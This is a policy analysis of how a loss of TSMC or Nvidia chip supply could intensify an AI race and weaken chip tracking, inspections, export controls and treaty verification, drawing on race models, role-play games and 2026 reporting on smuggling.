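A chip shortage that slowed every developer could still lead to racing. A company with half the chips it expected might finish its next model a year late and still skip safety tests in order to finish before a rival. The argument that a disruption would have this effect has four premises:

1. The disruption changes who is ahead, or who seems likely to be.
2. Companies and governments see this as a threat or an opportunity.
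3. They put their scarce computing power into more capable models and take it away from safety work.
4. They trust each other less, so no agreement restrains them.

All four are open to objection. The shortage might hurt everyone about equally, or drive out weaker competitors and give the leader time to be careful. A government might have little interest in the race its rival fears. Safety work may use so little compute that developers would gain almost nothing by using that compute elsewhere. And rivals who fear the same disaster may hold back even if they don't trust each other.

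### Who would lose more

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. It reports that China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the United States committed in the entire 2022 CHIPS Act, about $52 billion. Western developers still depend on Taiwan, so an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and give China a decisive lead.

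The argument is stronger for new chips than for those already in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent. If American developers received no new chips and Huawei kept making about 3 percent of today's world total a year, roughly its recent share, China would need more than 20 years to close the gap. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would need about four. So the West would probably lose more, but China wouldn't immediately take the lead.

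Even the four-year figure assumes that Chinese factories could keep expanding. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason point out that the country's electronics industry needs huge numbers of advanced chips from Taiwan and South Korea, and that SMIC, China's largest foundry, is several generations behind TSMC. Chinese factories also rely on ASML for parts and repairs. If the Netherlands responded to an invasion by ending that support, Huawei's output might fall. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could sustain them for long, because the sanctions would hurt everyone involved.

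An earthquake might favour China more than an invasion would. TSMC's customers would lose the same chips, but nobody would have a reason to cut off China's supply of chipmaking tools.

### Using the factories after a seizure

The balance would shift much faster if China captured TSMC's factories and could run them. If it made AI chips at half the world's present rate, it would close the gap in a little over a year.

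Yadav and Reason say this would require skilled engineers from TSMC and ASML to keep working and imported materials to keep arriving. They suggest the lithography machines might not run properly for even a day without someone managing them. The finished processors would also need South Korean or American high-bandwidth memory.

Taiwan could also try to make the factories useless. Yadav and Reason doubt that it would demolish them, since that would destroy the core of its own economy and probably wouldn't deter China. They find it more believable that engineers would quietly damage key equipment as a last resort. Evacuating irreplaceable staff would be difficult, because someone would have to identify them in advance.

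ASML might also be able to disable the machines from abroad. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024) summarises a Bloomberg report that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could shut down TSMC's extreme ultraviolet machines remotely. The report relied on anonymous sources, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment, according to TechCentral's version. An occupying army might disconnect the machines before anyone sent the command, but it would still lack ASML's spare parts.

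China would therefore be unlikely to get many advanced chips from captured factories in the first year or two. But the American government might not be sure of that. If it believed production was about to resume, it could press American developers to hurry even while the factories stood idle.

### How rivals react to a change in position

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why such mistakes are likely. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They may also face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. A sudden chip shortage would make this worse, because each government would know roughly what its own developers had but have to guess about the other side.

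But Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, a disruption might not lead China to race. American leaders could still start a race out of fear, and China might then feel it had to join.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave when a rival pulls ahead. Volunteers played a simple game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five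 chance of ending after each further round.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest analyses, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by about 1.8 or 1.9.

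The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

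In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

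A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind losing when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of safety levels where no team could do better by changing only its own.

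Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. For the second team, winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking only if se is greater than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake.

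At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If a chip shock cuts the lead to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

A chip shock could make the teams more equal by hitting the strongest ones hardest. Halving µ in the model has this effect. A shock could also leave fewer teams if small developers couldn't afford the remaining chips. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to both cases, with enmity set to 1.

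| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capabilities | If teams know only their own | If teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five, more equal | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, more equal | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The danger here always rises when the teams are more equal and always falls when there are fewer of them. If a shock did both, the effects would largely cancel out. Two closely matched teams that know their own capabilities are about as dangerous as five teams that are further apart.

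In the model, even a shortage that halved every team's capability would count as equalising, because it would halve the gaps between teams without changing how much they could gain by cutting corners. In reality that gain might shrink too, so this result depends heavily on how the model measures capability.

Adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

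*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) supports the idea that scarcity could give a leader time, but only if the leader gets far ahead. In the paper's model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Giving one developer much cheaper compute makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. A small advantage may make a disaster more likely. A shortage that left one company with twice its rivals' chips might therefore not reduce the risk.

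### When knowing a rival's position is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams are safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Companies that test their models every day can't realistically aim for that, so the more practical comparison is between teams that know only their own capabilities and teams that know everyone's.

Knowing a rival's position usually raises the danger when enmity is high or when capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a leader who sees that a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and µ (the importance of capability relative to cutting corners) at 3, the risk is about 8 percent if capabilities are private and 16 percent if they are public.

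The result reverses when enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more. With µ at 0.5 and the same enmity, the risk is 78 percent if capabilities are private and 67 percent if they are public. A weak team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities cuts corners just in case, but a team that can see it has a comfortable lead doesn't need to.

According to Jensen and colleagues, Emery-Xu and others found that revealing capabilities generally reduces risk, except in a fiercely contested race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. A war over Taiwan could create similar conditions.

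In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once and can't change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any moment. Openness is more useful in this model than in Armstrong's because a firm can respond to what it sees. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

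### Where scarce chips would go

Safety work competes with capability research for chips. Hendrycks and colleagues note that testing models and studying how to control them use compute that could otherwise speed up development, and that competition between countries can displace this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

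It is less clear that a developer would gain much by taking chips from safety researchers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety. In the main scenario, each company is assumed to use 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so moving all the safety compute into capability research would make that research only about 5 percent faster (√1.1 ≈ 1.05). It would also halve the rate at which the company learned about safety.

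Taking the chips that serve customers instead would make research about 38 percent faster (√1.9 ≈ 1.38). The company would lose the income it needed to buy scarce chips, but a government paying for a national project might accept that. So a developer that wanted to race would probably take chips from its customers first. It would be more tempted to skip tests than to take the chips used for them, since cancelling three months of testing would let it release its model three months sooner.

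A general chip shortage could even make developers safer, but only if better models are much harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute improves safety only if θ > α/β. Here α measures how fast safety improves with more compute, β measures how fast performance does, and θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and every developer halves the compute it uses for safety and for performance. Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent if θ is 1.5, but fall by 16 percent if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced AI.

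### Whether an agreement could hold

Fudenberg and Koh show how companies might restrain themselves without a treaty. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can slow down so that safety research keeps up. For risks in between, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

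Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and when firms are patient. A shortage that slowed capability work but not safety work would help with the first of these. However, it would also make firms wait longer for the profits from better models, and impatient firms are more likely to race.

Even when the firms pace themselves, the one that is behind races until it catches up. A chip shock that pushed one firm back would therefore make that firm race. This adds no danger in this model, because only the most advanced firm creates risk, but a real company in a hurry could cause an accident without being the leader.

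A war might weaken the fear that keeps rivals from racing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms whose existing technology remains dangerous even after they stop developing it. If they already face a severe risk, they have little left to protect, so they race for longer. The increase in risk from each advance is what restrains them. A government that thought it was about to lose a war might reason the same way about AI.

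Existing agreements would do little to slow a race. In September 2026, Nvidia and five large AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months, but one company slowing down alone would achieve much less.

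Some AI executives have shown a willingness to go further. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. They took these positions while chips were still arriving, and none of them can make commitments on China's behalf.

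### What happened in 43 role-playing games

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which players act out a race to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team can take two political actions, such as a blockade or a treaty offer, and decides what AI research to pursue. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcome, sometimes using dice.

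Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development in these games but didn't stop it, and they led to instability and mistrust. In one example, China blocked Taiwan's chip exports, which slowed American companies' research. The American response made the world less stable, even though the two sides contained the conflict.

In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. This set Western companies back considerably. In some games, China restarted production and increased its own chip supply. Even so, the facilitators concluded that events in Taiwan were important but did not usually decide the outcome.

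No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Companies often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves, then hurriedly added safety measures near the end. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, but they commonly broke these agreements. Military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave players a strong reason to deploy quickly. Games often went better when players paused development at an earlier stage.

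These results come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the paper. They had completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They shared lessons as they went, so their impressions aren't independent. A colleague who had not run any games asked each of them to list their observations separately before they compared notes, which probably reduced this problem but couldn't remove it.

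The finding that disruptions slow AI without stopping it is especially weak evidence. The facilitator decides how much damage a blockade does, so the finding mostly reflects what three well-informed people thought would happen. The players' decisions are more informative, but the players were mainly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and many worked on AI or were training to. They may have a poor idea of how Chinese leaders would behave. The game also ends soon after someone deploys the most advanced AI, so a team that waits may never get its turn, while a real company that waited could still be in business the following year.

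The games also cannot show that chip disruptions cause racing, because teams nearly always raced when research was public, whether or not there was trouble in Taiwan. To measure the effect of a disruption, someone would have to run many similar games, cut off the chip supply in a random half of them, and compare how the players treated safety.

### Before, during and after the shortage

Developers could start racing before any chips were lost. If they expected a blockade, they might buy all the chips they could and start their largest training runs early. They would still have plenty of computing power, so they could move quickly as well as carelessly.

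Governments might also act early. The Wall Street Journal's opinion article *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that the United States can't let its chief rival control the industry the AI race depends on. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* suggests that China's leaders might accept a global depression if taking Taiwan gave them a lasting advantage in AI. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that this kind of thinking greatly exaggerates the importance of chips, since China wanted Taiwan long before the island made any. But even a mistaken belief that Taiwan will decide the race could make American developers hurry.

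During the shortage, developers would move more slowly because their stock of chips had stopped growing. Those that raced would do so by taking over other users' chips, keeping results secret and shortening tests. A war would do the most harm to trust during the shortage.

After the shortage, the order of deliveries could decide who was ahead. Yadav and Reason warn that Western countries might take more risks if China seemed to be catching up, and the first new chips would be their chance to pull away again. A government that shared these chips equally among its developers would keep them close together, which is the dangerous case in the Armstrong model. Giving nearly all the chips to one company could let it be more careful. But the Chinese government might see this as an American attempt to win the race, and tell its own developers to speed up.

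## Would it weaken monitoring?

Although knowing a rival's position can make an AI race more dangerous, no limit on AI development can work unless inspectors know how many AI chips exist, where they are, who runs them and what they are used for. This information comes from several kinds of records, and losing a supplier would damage some of them much more than others.

### Where the information comes from

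The table gives the main sources and the likely effect on each if TSMC or Nvidia stopped operating.

| Source | What it shows | If TSMC is lost | If Nvidia is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry production records | How many chips exist | Past totals survive, unless a war puts them out of reach | Survive |
| Sales records | Who first bought each chip | Decay as chips change hands | Decay faster, because nobody follows up past sales |
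| On-chip location reports | Roughly where a chip is | Continue on equipped chips but stop spreading | May fail at once |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents chips, and how heavily they use them | Survive | Survive |
| Site inspections | How many chips a building holds and, with more access, what they do | Survive while governments admit inspectors | Survive while governments admit inspectors |

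Production records are the best starting point for tracking AI chips because so few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number at fewer than 20, and describes tracking new chips from factory to data centre as comparatively easy. The millions of chips already in use are harder to trace because nobody has tracked them centrally. TSMC's past production figures would still be correct if an earthquake stopped its factories, but an invasion could put those figures, and the staff who can explain them, under Chinese control on the first day.

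Nvidia's sales records let the United States see who first buys the company's chips, but the records become less accurate each time a chip is resold. Resales would be more common in a shortage, because developers with more money would buy chips from those with less.

Location reports depend on a company to run the servers that send the signals, keep the list of genuine keys and update the software. If Nvidia went bankrupt and nobody took over that work, its chips would keep computing, but inspectors would no longer receive the chips' locations.

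Inspections depend least on suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which each country declares the data centres that hold AI chips, and inspectors check that a random sample of the declared chips is there. Gates and cameras cover the time between visits. This is technically possible today, whereas secure on-chip mechanisms are at least two years away. Inspections need no new AI chips, but inspectors need permission to enter, which governments fighting over Taiwan would be unlikely to give each other.

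Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In one proposed method, the data centre records every job its chips run, and inspectors repeat parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. The unexplained chip-hours should then be too few for a forbidden training run. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of a month's chip-hours at a data centre with 10,000 chips, the rest is equivalent to 500 chips running all month.

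Another method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that each group can serve users but the groups can't train a large model together. It would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, so a chip shortage wouldn't prevent it either.

### How quickly a new feature would spread

On-chip mechanisms that require new hardware would be weakened most, because they spread only as new chips arrive. Suppose every chip sold after a certain day has a monitoring feature, and sales, measured in computing power, double every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates they have been. If sales have always grown at that rate, the installed stock also doubles every nine months.

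Call the stock on launch day 1. None of it has the feature. After t months the total is 2^(t/9), and the chips without the feature still amount to 1, so the share covered is:

coverage = 1 − 2^(−t/9)

This gives 37 percent after six months and 75 percent after eighteen.

Suppose supply falls at month six to 20 percent of that month's rate and stays there. Just before the drop, the stock is 1.59 and sales are 0.122 a month. A fifth of that rate is 0.024 a month, which adds 0.29 over the next year. At month eighteen the stock is therefore 1.88 instead of 4, and the feature covers 0.88 ÷ 1.88, or about 47 percent.

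The result depends heavily on when the loss comes.

| When supply falls | Coverage at month 18 if sales continue at 20% | Coverage at month 18 with no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 22% | 0% |
| Month 6 | 47% | 37% |
| Month 12 | 64% | 60% |
| Never | 75% | 75% |

An early loss is worse because most of the coverage would have come from chips not yet made. A loss now would be early, since no such feature is in production.

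For some purposes, the percentages overstate the damage. The disruption doesn't create any unmonitored chips. Unmonitored computing power at month eighteen is 1 in every row of the table, while monitored computing power varies. If a treaty forbids training runs above a fixed number of operations, a secret project could break it just as easily with or without the disruption. But if the worry is that a secret project could overtake the developers who obey the rules, the percentage matters. With undisturbed supply, the monitored chips have three times the computing power of the unmonitored ones, but after a loss at month six they have slightly less.

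The calculation also assumes that no chips wear out, in which case coverage would not reach 75 percent until about month 105, more than eight years after the disruption. If every chip lasted exactly four years, the unmonitored ones would fail first because they are the oldest, and coverage would reach 75 percent at about month 40. The real delay would probably fall between the two.

Engineers might avoid much of this delay by adding a tamper-proof enclosure with a monitoring processor to chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version that only reports location might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit. The processor can be far simpler than an AI chip, so a less advanced factory could presumably make it, and the scheme might survive the loss of TSMC's leading factories. But engineers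 would need physical access to every chip, so inspectors would have to find them first.

### Location checks at the end of 2026

Some location checks need only software. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, thought Nvidia had already built much of the necessary technology into its products. Independent experts agreed.

Nvidia now has a product, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool combines data that servers report about themselves with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

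Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips so far. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, together they would provide only about 0.6 percent of the AI computing power sold worldwide. But software can spread much faster than hardware, and Nvidia could extend the requirement to other customers without making any new chips.

Nvidia might find it harder to get cloud providers to accept monitoring if it had no chips to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Providers presumably agree because they want more chips. If Nvidia had a fifth of its usual supply, buyers would compete for those chips and Nvidia could insist on stricter checks. If it had none, it could still withhold repairs and software updates, but a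 provider would have less to lose by switching off the monitoring tool.

Software checks are also better suited to catching smugglers than to enforcing a treaty between states. They work only while each chip's key stays secret, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes existing chips as probably insecure against the most capable governments.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require checks on exported chips. The department could choose location signals, but it could also accept inspections or, as Newsroom America reports, a company's own statement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would let an owner move chips before inspectors arrived.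 Rehman claims no legal experience, but this is a reasonable reading of the text.

The bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. That favours software and audits over new hardware, so losing TSMC would delay it less. But it applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. It would therefore leave out two groups of chips that a treaty would have to cover: those that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, and apparently those already abroad, until they next change hands.

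Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). When supporters first tried to add three such measures in July, China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). China would be unlikely to accept an American-run tracking system as the basis for a treaty.

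### Smuggling when chips are scarce

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

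The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia had complied with export controls and that the smuggling happened further along a complicated supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer." Huang also described Nvidia's attempt to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Servers often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Megaspeed blocked some checks, apparently because it didn't want Nvidia to look in every box, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

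Sales records would have shown who bought those servers but not whether they were still in the boxes. Location software wouldn't have helped either, because a server has to be switched on to reply. The sums involved can be large. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts at $13.3 billion, although that figure measures sales, not smuggling. In March, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Prosecutions cover only the cases investigators discover, so they can't show how many chips smugglers have moved in total.

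This is some evidence that scarcity creates a black market. Export controls made Nvidia's best chips scarce in China while buyers elsewhere could still get them, and smugglers brought them in. If TSMC were lost, chips would be scarce everywhere. Prices would rise, and more owners would be tempted to sell to a buyer who didn't want to appear in a registry.

But smugglers would also have fewer new chips to divert. Suppose they normally take 2 of every 100 new chips. If supply fell to a fifth, they would have to take 10 of every 100 to get the same number. If deliveries stopped, unopened boxes would soon run out, and smugglers would have to get chips from working data centres. Owners would notice the loss of a running server much sooner than the loss of a boxed one. If the owner were the smuggler, though, only an inspection or a missing location signal would reveal the sale.

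A shortage would probably increase the share of chips that smugglers handle, but it might not increase the number. It would almost certainly increase ordinary legal resale, which could do as much damage to the records as smuggling. If a university sold its old H100s to a start-up, for example, an inspector who relied on Nvidia's sales records would still look for them at the university.

Some users don't need to move the chips. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would find these chips where they should be. Only the cloud company's records could show who was using them, and those records would still be available after the loss of a chip supplier. They would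 also become more important, since developers who couldn't buy chips would try to rent them.

### Factories outside the registry

The loss of TSMC would encourage other companies to make AI chips, and some of them might not report to the same registry. If world sales fell to 20 percent of their present rate and Huawei's stayed the same, Huawei's share of new chips would rise from about 3 to 15 percent. The mix of installed chips would change much more slowly, because a year of Huawei's output at its present rate is less than 3 percent of the computing power already installed.

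The problem could grow over the next few years if TSMC's factories were gone for good, because even countries that had been content to buy from Taiwan would have a reason to build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute, along with diversion and evasion. Diversion and evasion would both become easier if inspectors had to collect records from many producers instead of one.

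Replacement chips might also be too weak to be registered as AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes its definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which use total performance, performance per unit of chip area, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. Factories with older equipment would make less powerful processors, and a developer that couldn't get anything better might connect large numbers of them. If each one fell below the threshold, none would appear in the registry. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then have to track many more chips, including some in ordinary computers.

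New factories are hard to hide while ASML is the only source of extreme ultraviolet machines. Tracking those machines would probably make it possible to prevent secret production of advanced chips for years, although very capable AI might help someone find another way to make them. ASML's engineers visit customers' factories to maintain the machines, so if ASML itself were the lost supplier, fewer outsiders would know over time which machines were still running and where.

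### Chips for the inspectors

Inspectors need computing power to repeat parts of a developer's declared work and to test models for dangerous abilities. In a shortage, they would have to compete for chips with the companies they were inspecting.

Higher prices for computing power could make inspectors much less likely to catch a developer that falsifies its training records. Suppose a developer divides its record of a training run into many equal segments and has falsified 1 percent of them. Inspectors rerun segments chosen at random, and rerunning a false one always exposes it. If they can afford to rerun 300 segments, their chance of catching the developer is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If the price of computing power triples and their budget stays the same, they can rerun only 100 segments, and the chance falls to about 63 percent.

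A government could prevent this by reserving chips for inspectors before a shortage began. Inspectors would need only a small share of the world's chips, but both sides would have to trust the ones they used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order" even without a shortage, because each side might suspect the other of tampering with the hardware. If the two governments wanted new chips that both had watched being made, the loss of TSMC could delay the facility by years.

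If a developer also cut its own safety tests, outsiders would know less about what its models could do, and counting its chips could not provide the missing information.

### Counting a stock that has stopped growing

A shortage would make one part of the inspectors' job, counting chips, much easier. Suppose they need a year to count every AI chip in the world. With normal growth, the stock would reach 2.5 times its original size in that time, so a count of the chips that existed at the start would cover only 40 percent of the stock at the end. If sales fell to 20 percent of the present rate, the count would cover about 85 percent, and with no new chips it would cover all of them.

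Inspectors could also learn more by comparing the count with production records. In normal times, many sold chips are still waiting to be installed, so an inspector can't assume that a missing chip has been smuggled. After a year without deliveries, operators would have installed nearly all the chips they had, so one that still didn't appear in any data centre would be much more suspicious.

The largest data centres would stay visible because they would still need as much power and cooling as before. Inspectors might even have fewer places to inspect if leading developers took over chips from smaller users and moved them into their own buildings.

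But a government would not hide a forbidden project in a large data centre. Searching for undeclared sites might work if inspectors only had to find those with more than 50,000 chips, but better methods of distributed training could let several smaller sites train one model together. A government could split 100,000 chips among 20 buildings, with 5,000 in each. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and from a distance AI chips look much like other computers. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings.

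Whether inspectors could take advantage of a shortage would therefore depend on its cause. After an earthquake, the United States and China could use the years of reconstruction to count the existing chips, and then register new ones as production resumed. After an invasion of Taiwan, each would probably have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and studies of the other's power grid. These methods might reveal most of the very large data centres, but they would be a poor way to find 5,000 chips in a rented warehouse.

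## Whether safety plans can rest on chokepoints

A plan to control AI through a chip supplier works only if the supplier keeps operating and the government with authority over it cooperates. The plan also fails if buyers can get chips elsewhere, or if using the control destroys it by prompting buyers to build a replacement or a rival to attack the supplier.

A disaster at TSMC would stop the supplier's production, but the other assumptions can fail even when every factory runs normally. In January 2025 the US government published a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for AI exports and, for the first time, placed export controls on the weights (learned numbers) of the most advanced closed models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the government rescinded the framework that May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The government kept the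 underlying legal powers and later used them to require a licence for exporting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

### Which plans need new chips

Some plans act on chips as they leave the factory, while others require only knowing where existing chips are and who uses them.

| Plan | Does it need new chips? | Most doubtful assumption | If TSMC is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes | Buyers can't go elsewhere | Almost nothing is left to refuse |
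| New on-chip mechanisms | Yes | The supplier keeps operating | They stop spreading |
| Chip registries | No, once someone has counted the existing chips | Governments cooperate | Records age as owners resell chips |
| Cloud oversight | No | Governments cooperate | It continues |
| Verified international halt | No, but it must control any that are made | Governments cooperate | New supply dries up, but replacement factories may escape control |
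| Threatened sabotage | No | Rivals believe the threat | Damage to a data centre lasts longer |

Export controls work only on chips that haven't been sold yet. Ansari points out that they also rely on abilities they don't provide: checking who uses a chip after the sale, detecting when it has passed through a third country, and stopping banned customers from renting equivalent computing power. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a technical defence against chip trafficking, notes that investigators in such cases reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

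*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. That is a serious leak, but China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so export controls are probably still having an effect.

The effect of a company's failure on its on-chip mechanisms depends on their design. A chip that only reports its location would keep computing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a stricter design, in which a chip stops working unless it receives a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals. If Nvidia issued those signatures monthly and then collapsed, every chip with the feature would stop within a month. This would be far more severe than the loss of TSMC, after which existing chips would keep working. Hospitals and banks that relied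 on the chips would demand an emergency override, which smugglers could also use to keep their chips running.

Cloud oversight needs only customer records and a government that asks for them, but it is limited by that government's jurisdiction. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), export controls do not prevent users in a restricted country from renting chips in an unrestricted one, unless sanctions name those users. The American rule that took effect in November narrows this gap, but a customer can still rent Huawei's chips from a Chinese provider.

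### What a verified halt takes from the supply chain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international halt into three jobs: stopping misuse of chips in monitored buildings, making sure that all new chips go to those buildings, and finding hidden existing chips. Only the second job, tracking new chips, relies on concentrated suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible today because there are so few foundries, packaging plants and memory makers that governments could, in the worst case, stop production altogether.

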